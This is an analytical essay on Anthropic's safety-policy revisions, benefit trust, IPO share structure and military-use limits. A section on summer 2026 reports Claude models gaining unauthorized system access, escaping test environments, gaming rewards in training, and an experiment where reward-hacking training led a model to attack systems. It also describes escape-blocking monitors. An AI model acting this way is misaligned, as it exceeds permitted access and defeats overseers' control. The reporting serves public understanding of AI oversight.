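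People also dispute what Anthropic promised in its early years. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained a first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the public's attention. Anthropic probably gave up a lot by waiting, so its decision to wait is good evidence that its founding story affected an early choice.

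In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it outperformed GPT-4 on common tests. Several people concerned with AI safety said that Anthropic's leaders had given them the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic's published wording was softer, and private assurances are hard to check. Amodei now accepts part of the criticism. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

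### The pledge of September 2023

Anthropic turned its founding story into a procedure in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic (2023) defined AI safety levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a degree of dangerous capability with the safeguards it requires. The policy covered catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

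A chess program belonged at ASL-1. Anthropic put its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write the tests for that level before training any ASL-3 model.

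The safeguards were of two kinds. Containment measures protected a model from theft or escape, and Anthropic needed them in place to keep training. Deployment measures limited misuse and had to be ready before release. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic also said in a footnote that a model could drop to a lower level if defenses improved, but not because other companies had released equally dangerous models. It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

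The policy influenced other companies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the AI governance research organization GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. This is about the best evidence for the Race to the Top, though it is harder to tell how far the companies copied Anthropic's caution as well as its document.

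### Two years of amendments

Anthropic loosened the pledge several times before it removed it. In October 2024 it widened the emergency exception. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would have had to make the case for regulation to the US government at the same time. OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later.

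In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before developing models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. It added some new thresholds but never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Later that month it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time.

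Anthropic made the May change because it thought that someone planning a biological attack was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to recruit an employee to steal a model. Even so, Anthropic edited the standard and then met the edited version, which makes its compliance less impressive.

Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers (separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what Claude answers). Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with making it build them and describes the cost as reasonable. It applied the safeguards without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The pledge led to this safety work, but it never led to a publicly known pause in training.

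Anthropic was approaching a harder case by early 2026. On February 10, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, which was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

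### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in the opening sentence of version 2.2 (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, does not contain that sentence.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require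 security close to the research organization RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop theft by hostile states.

It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also added a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which must explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those pose significant extra risks. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.

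A "highly capable" model here means one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In practice, Anthropic would test whether the model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

The term also determines when Anthropic must still delay. An appendix on competitors commits it to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must wait until its own safeguards match theirs. A third commitment, to adopt a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar, does not require delay.

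A single careless competitor at that level would cancel the second commitment. The first commitment is almost the reverse of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, which binds OpenAI most clearly when it is far behind. Neither company has promised to stop in a close race against a careless rival.

### A model that outruns its safeguards

Suppose Anthropic has its ASL-3 protections in place when it tests a model still in training. The model could help a moderately funded team of experts make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Defenses against theft by a hostile state will take another six months, and a rival with no such defenses is two months behind. Suppose also that Anthropic had defined ASL-4, as it promised, and that the standard required those defenses.

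If the 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop training for six months, a rival that was two months behind and kept the same pace would be four months ahead when Anthropic resumed. Anthropic could not use the rival's model as a reason to restart early unless the situation counted as an extreme emergency.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic could continue, but it would have to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, work out the most likely routes to an attack, and send policymakers its recommendations. Its Risk Report would have to state whether it met the standard it recommends to the industry. If Anthropic justified continuing mainly by pointing to the risks from rivals' models, the report would need approval from its board and its benefit trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

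Other circumstances would change the answer under version 3.0, but not under the 2023 policy.

| Situation when safeguards are not ready | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rival close behind | Pause | No commitment to delay |
| Clear lead, and the model could automate AI research | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Every rival at that level has strong safeguards, and the model could automate AI research | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
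| Clear lead, and the model could help make weapons but not automate AI research | Pause | No commitment to delay |

The last row is the hardest to defend. Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by arguing that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. With a clear lead, it could pause without that happening, whatever the danger, yet it limited the commitment to highly capable models.

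### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected its thresholds to show the world when AI became dangerous, but test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly and that US policy had turned toward competitiveness. Finally, it thought a company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security by itself.

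Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter with *TIME*. He said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a passage that Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reproduces. Futurism quotes him as adding that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Some of Anthropic's reasons are better than others. Ambiguous tests are a poor argument for dropping the pledge to pause, because Anthropic had already shown that it could apply safeguards under uncertainty. It also cited RAND's view that security level 5 is "currently not possible", but that does not explain why it turned level 4 into a recommendation for the industry as well. The point about competitors is stronger. Williams and Freund agree with it, but would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing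 for the safety goals.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company won't keep. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, and a Risk Report with the same bad news would attract less attention. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

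Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *TIME* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into triage because methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the emphasis on transparency but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

People also disagree about how firm the old pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the pledge an implied commitment, according to Williams and Freund. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". But the policy itself contains the words "we commit to pause", and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct people who took the pledge to be binding.

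### What the founding story did

Anthropic's founding story helped to produce the pledge and later helped to justify removing it. The founders wanted to be careful and also to stay near the front so that others would follow them. In 2023 these aims seemed compatible, because a pause was a distant possibility and other developers might copy a strict policy. By 2026 a pause looked likely to make Anthropic fall behind. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that responsible developers who paused alone would "lose their ability to do safety research". This argument is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the founders' reason for building AI.

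Some evidence suggests that the story delayed the change. The pledge lasted two years and five months, and Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy but thought this would betray the policy's intent. But it rewrote the policy before a pause had done it any harm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses expected to want to get free later, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he did. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could change the policy by a vote after consulting the trust.

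Competitive pressure alone could explain much of the change. Semafor notes that the head of Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. In 2025, OpenAI had made its own exception for careless rivals. Three companies with different founding stories reached much the same position, so Anthropic's story probably affected how it explained the change more than its decision to make it.

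### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Critics had taken version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would no longer pause, and version 3.1, in April, clarified that it could pause whenever it thought best. By version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the appendix on competitors stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. This statement of intent leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

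Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, however, reduced staff access to the reports. Anthropic had promised to show the full, unredacted versions to all employees with regular security clearance, but now it need only show them to at least 200. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

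The most technical change may matter most, because it affects when a model counts as highly capable. A model can qualify by doubling the rate of AI progress. Progress multiplies, so if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate means they improve 81-fold (9 × 9). In July Anthropic specified that it would compare the actual rate with past rates, not with the rate there would have been without AI tools. Suppose improvement would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate (3 × 3 = 9), but the model does not meet this condition. Anthropic chose this comparison because it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, and a steady ninefold rate is not one.

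Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He gave no figure to compare with the threshold. If the acceleration continues, whether the promises in the appendix apply could soon depend on the definition.

### The slowdown of summer 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development, but it had also argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). On July 30, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. A contractor had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. On August 4,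 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately included internet access. Anthropic had turned off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for all of these tests.

Nolan reported that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes something narrower.

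| What Anthropic paused | For how long | Position on August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Not stated | Running again under new rules |
| Its own cybersecurity tests of those models | "Briefly" | Running again |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for those models | Several weeks | Mostly running, with some still paused |

Anthropic did not report stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or withdrawing any product. It used the time to build a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, and to strengthen the isolated environments in which models run. Its only layer of defense had been the configuration of the test environment.

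Anthropic also thought that flawed training had made the models reckless. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on building biological weapons when an automated grader rewarded this. Neither the same model before that training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment supports the decision to pause the riskiest tasks until somebody had checked them.

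Some of the slowing came before the incidents. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic gave up training progress and product work without a public scandal to respond to. The steps also made commercial sense, since a company can lose a great deal if someone steals its best model or the model learns to cheat.

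The pause in August is weaker evidence for the influence of the founding story. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks the same month, after a worse incident. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public, as Nolan notes, which gave them good reason to look safe. Anthropic did not say that the RSP required the pause.

### The six-week delay

In September Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow how fast they improve AI, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and companies coordinate on pace, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first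 step.

Amodei still thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. His view is compatible with that year's RSP, which required a pause only once a model became dangerous, but it suggests that he never thought pausing was good in itself.

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from improving models to projects that included alignment. The delay could last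 longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

This was close to what the 2023 pledge would have required. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and held back training until they improved. It did this nine months after deleting the obligation, while competitors were still building models. Kaplan had said in February that stopping would not help anyone.

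The delay was a substantial sacrifice. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. The delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic follows rules set in advance, because the company had "recently decided" on the higher standard and chose to delay at about the same time. Amodei also says that no incident prompted the delay, but two months earlier he had named OpenAI's break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. The founding story may have made Anthropic more willing than others to act on that fear, but OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a company without that story could also pause.

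Critics outside the company wanted more from Amodei's essay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called it a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, which Amodei rejects as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

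That belief now matters because in January Anthropic will judge for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. Outside evaluators had started working inside the company by the end of November, and part of their job is to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. This will be easier if Anthropic writes down the standard before deciding whether it has met it.

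## Anthropic's benefit trust and its stock offering

Anthropic's executives will judge in January whether the company is ready to train its next model, but they answer to a board of directors, which can also rewrite a safety policy, as it did in February 2026. To make Anthropic's purpose last, the founders therefore had to settle who would choose the directors. They decided to give the power to choose most of them, in stages, to people with no financial stake in the company.

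Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Anthropic's directors have no specific instructions for balancing this purpose against the interests of shareholders and others. But OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in matters of safety and security.

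### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of stock for a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted its directors to have the right "accountability and incentives" when their decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Its trustees manage it to achieve a goal, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. It has up to five trustees, who own no stock in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. At first they could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance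 notice of some major decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Fried and Reiter date the trust's design to June 2023, five months before Altman's dismissal, so it can't have been a response to that event. Anthropic's founders did, however, have firsthand knowledge of OpenAI's older arrangement, in which nonprofit directors chose their own successors and investors had no say. They publicly drew the fairly general lesson that directors need some accountability to the public as well as to stockholders, but their design suggests more specific lessons. They kept the idea of a controlling body with no financial stake, but avoided the charitable form and let a large enough majority of stockholders end the arrangement. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that Anthropic could have chosen any structure it wanted, whereas starting as a nonprofit had limited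 OpenAI's options.

By October 2026, the only original trustee remaining of five was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. One seat was empty. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the current four built a career in it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

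Directors appointed by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board on April 14, 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. Anthropic had replaced its pledge to pause two months earlier, before the trust had appointed most of the board.

The majority was also short-lived. The trust chose four of the board's seven directors, but one of the trust's directors resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. For more than four months, the trust's directors could have lost a vote that split the board along those lines because the trustees had not filled the vacancy.

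### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) calls the initial public offering (IPO) the largest ever. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

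Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which separate ownership of the company from control over it.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
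| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before the Class F plan, which was meant to help protect them from outside shareholders.

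The founders' share of the vote far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. These figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in all. The seven founders therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic, but they control 50.1 percent of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same share of the vote.

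The founders lose this power if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, kept all five classes of stock but said Anthropic would authorize Class E immediately before completing the offering instead of upon completion.

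### Electing a director

Public investors who dislike a delay in training might oppose the re-election of a director who supported it. If that director holds one of the trust's seats, the investors could not block the re-election even if they owned every Class A share, because only the trust votes on that seat.

If the director holds another seat, the founders' Class F share counts alongside Class A, which has 49.9 percent of the total vote. If the founders support the director and 90 percent of the Class A votes go against, the opponents have about 44.9 percent of the total and the director wins with 55.1 percent. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

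The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't reach a majority, their company must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. In the example, the opponents would then have 90 percent of the vote and would defeat the director. A deadlock would be rare while all seven founders remain, because a yes-or-no vote in which all seven take part always produces a majority. It would require a founder to abstain or leave, or a choice between several candidates.

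### Changing the trust's powers

Suppose the founders want to reduce the trust's control from a majority of the board to a single seat. One way would be to amend the certificate of incorporation. Under the version that loops examined shortly before the offering, Anthropic could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes of stock, so the trustees could block the conversion.

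The other way is to override the trustees, and for three years outsiders could not tell how that worked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. A writer known as loops found no such power in the certificate and concluded that it must be in the private trust agreement. The trust was supposed to represent the public, but the public could not see its rules until Anthropic filed agreements covering the trust and the founders with the prospectus for its stock offering.

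Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trustees would prevail over public investors, and over founders without employee support, but not over founders and employees who were sufficiently united.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees could defeat their board only by threatening to quit. At Anthropic, employees who sided with the founders against the trust could oppose it by voting. This might make a crisis less destructive, since nobody would have to quit. It also makes the mission depend on the wishes of employees, who own stock too. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note, published in *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, which calls employees paid in stock "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a social mission. Anthropic's recruitment of people worried about AI may weaken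 that effect, but many of them became rich in November.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic stated its founding purpose on the first page of the prospectus, describing its legal form as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. It also restated its mission for investors, who could see the mission as a selling point because businesses may prefer a careful supplier.

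Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic presents the same commitments as reasons for investors to hesitate, listing its governance structure among the risks of buying its stock. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies have had to give shareholders. The November amendment added more text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

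Mowshowitz thought the prospectus much tamer than Anthropic's usual language. He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and he thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also reports that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. In an essay only a month earlier, Amodei had given AI's growing role in its own development as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. The positions are compatible, because a company can depend on a process and still want everyone to slow it. But the prospectus presents a plan for growth based on a process that the essay describes mainly as a danger.

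Anthropic also described the trust more modestly. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it said the trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In the prospectus, it said the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees can advise the company and choose directors, but they cannot stop a model's release themselves.

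The legal setting explains some of these differences. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of and tone down any promise that might not hold. A warning about extinction in a list of risk factors is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The prospectus's modest description of the trust is probably more reliable than the one in the July announcement.

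The prospectus may have understated Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz thought so at the time, although he also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Amodei disclosed the six-week delay in pretraining eleven days after trading began.

### Who measures the public benefit

Before the offering, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's governance gives it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). In the article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". The AP also noted that Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where the motto had no legal force. Anthropic's purpose has legal force, but only as one of several interests that its directors must balance.

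Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is an example of this leeway. Anthropic divides success into five parts, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to making sure everyone shares in AI's benefits. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". But Anthropic chose the five parts and assessed itself against them, and the trust wrote closing comments.

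Many of the foreword's examples are things people did with Claude, such as speeding up reports on an Ebola outbreak or finding security flaws in widely used software. These benefits are real, but they come from using Anthropic's product, so by this measure the company usually serves the public by selling more of it. The measure would be much less useful if Anthropic ought to sell less.

### Mission guardians and the Ben & Jerry's precedent

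Fried and Reiter think the greater danger may be a trust that acts too boldly. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

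When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. The directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months.

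The directors also failed to achieve their own goal. They believed selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls was inconsistent with the company's mission, but in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell it there permanently. Three years later Unilever spun off its ice cream business, so the directors could no longer harm the rest of the company.

Fried and Reiter start with incentives. Shareholders can pay directors in stock and replace them if profits disappoint. Guardians answer only to themselves, and nobody can pay them according to how much they benefit society, because nobody can measure that well. Critics have usually concluded that guardians will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, hurting investors and defeating their own mission. They count OpenAI's board as an example, because directors who did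 not trust Altman lost their seats while he kept his job.

This would explain why Anthropic let a supermajority of stockholders remove its trustees, a power that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch" and Anthropic calls a "failsafe". Trustees who know they can be dismissed may push the company somewhat toward caution but will probably avoid a fight that could destroy it. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the trustees also have less power to protect the public as a result.

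Their theory is plausible, but it rests on two failed arrangements, one of which had worked for two decades. A company as large as Unilever can also lose market value for reasons unrelated to ice cream. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The OpenAI case also fits a different explanation, because employees and Microsoft defeated OpenAI's board without any formal power to remove it. Anthropic's trustees could meet the same resistance if they tried to block a release that most of the company wanted.

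In May 2026, before Anthropic published its plans for Class F, Fried and Reiter expected the threat of removal by investors to restrain the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right about the new structure, the trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders and employees. Gioino's June headline that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission no longer describes the company well.

### The case for founder control

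Supporters of founder control can argue that shareholders are the main threat to the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cited Twitter as an example in the Associated Press article. Musk offered so much money that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer would also have to overcome the founders' 50.1 percent. The founders' pledge to give away most of their stock gives them less personal reason to seek a high share price, and Class F lets them keep the pledge without losing control.

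However, founders with no story about dangerous AI often want the same protection. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Class F is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's founding story shaped its structure. The trust is much better evidence because it is rare. Gioino notes that even Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to start their own companies, did not adopt anything like it.

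The founders gave up some control in 2023 when they agreed to let outsiders choose most of the board. In 2026 they took more voting power than they had ever had, and investors still bought a record amount of stock. Class F protects the founders' decisions, whether or not they are careful. If four of the seven came to believe that Anthropic should race ahead, public shareholders could not outvote them. The trust's directors could still object, unless the founders persuaded enough employees to overrule the trust.

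Voting control also doesn't reduce the company's financial commitments. Rijo reports that Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power by November, while its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, though Anthropic's revenue has been growing quickly. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic paused for long enough to miss those targets, it could lose money it needs for computing power, even if the founders and the trust agreed that pausing was right.

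## Limits on military use at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind and Anthropic had both set limits on how armed forces could use their AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but is only one of Anthropic's investors. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that AI companies accept any lawful use of their models. Google eventually agreed, but Anthropic refused, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems.

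### DeepMind's founding and its sale to Google

DeepMind's mission since 2010 has been to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes an August 2010 conference talk in which Hassabis first named the company publicly. Hassabis proposed that researchers trying to build AGI copy the brain's general methods instead of its physical wiring.

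OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google and Anthropic's to OpenAI, but DeepMind's founders had no leading laboratory to react to. They presented themselves as scientists who would work carefully on a very deep problem. IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that the company said it started from the premise that AI should stay under "meaningful human control". Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) reports that Hassabis warned in 2022 against "moving fast and breaking things" and complained that some people in the field did not realize they were handling dangerous material.

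The same story gave the founders a reason to sell to Google, which paid about $600 million. Hodson reports that DeepMind had cash in the bank and planned to fund its research by designing games. But Google had far more money and computing power. Business Chief's *Inside Google Deepmind's CEO's Plans For The Future of AI* later quoted Hassabis as saying that what mattered was "not the money, it was the mission".

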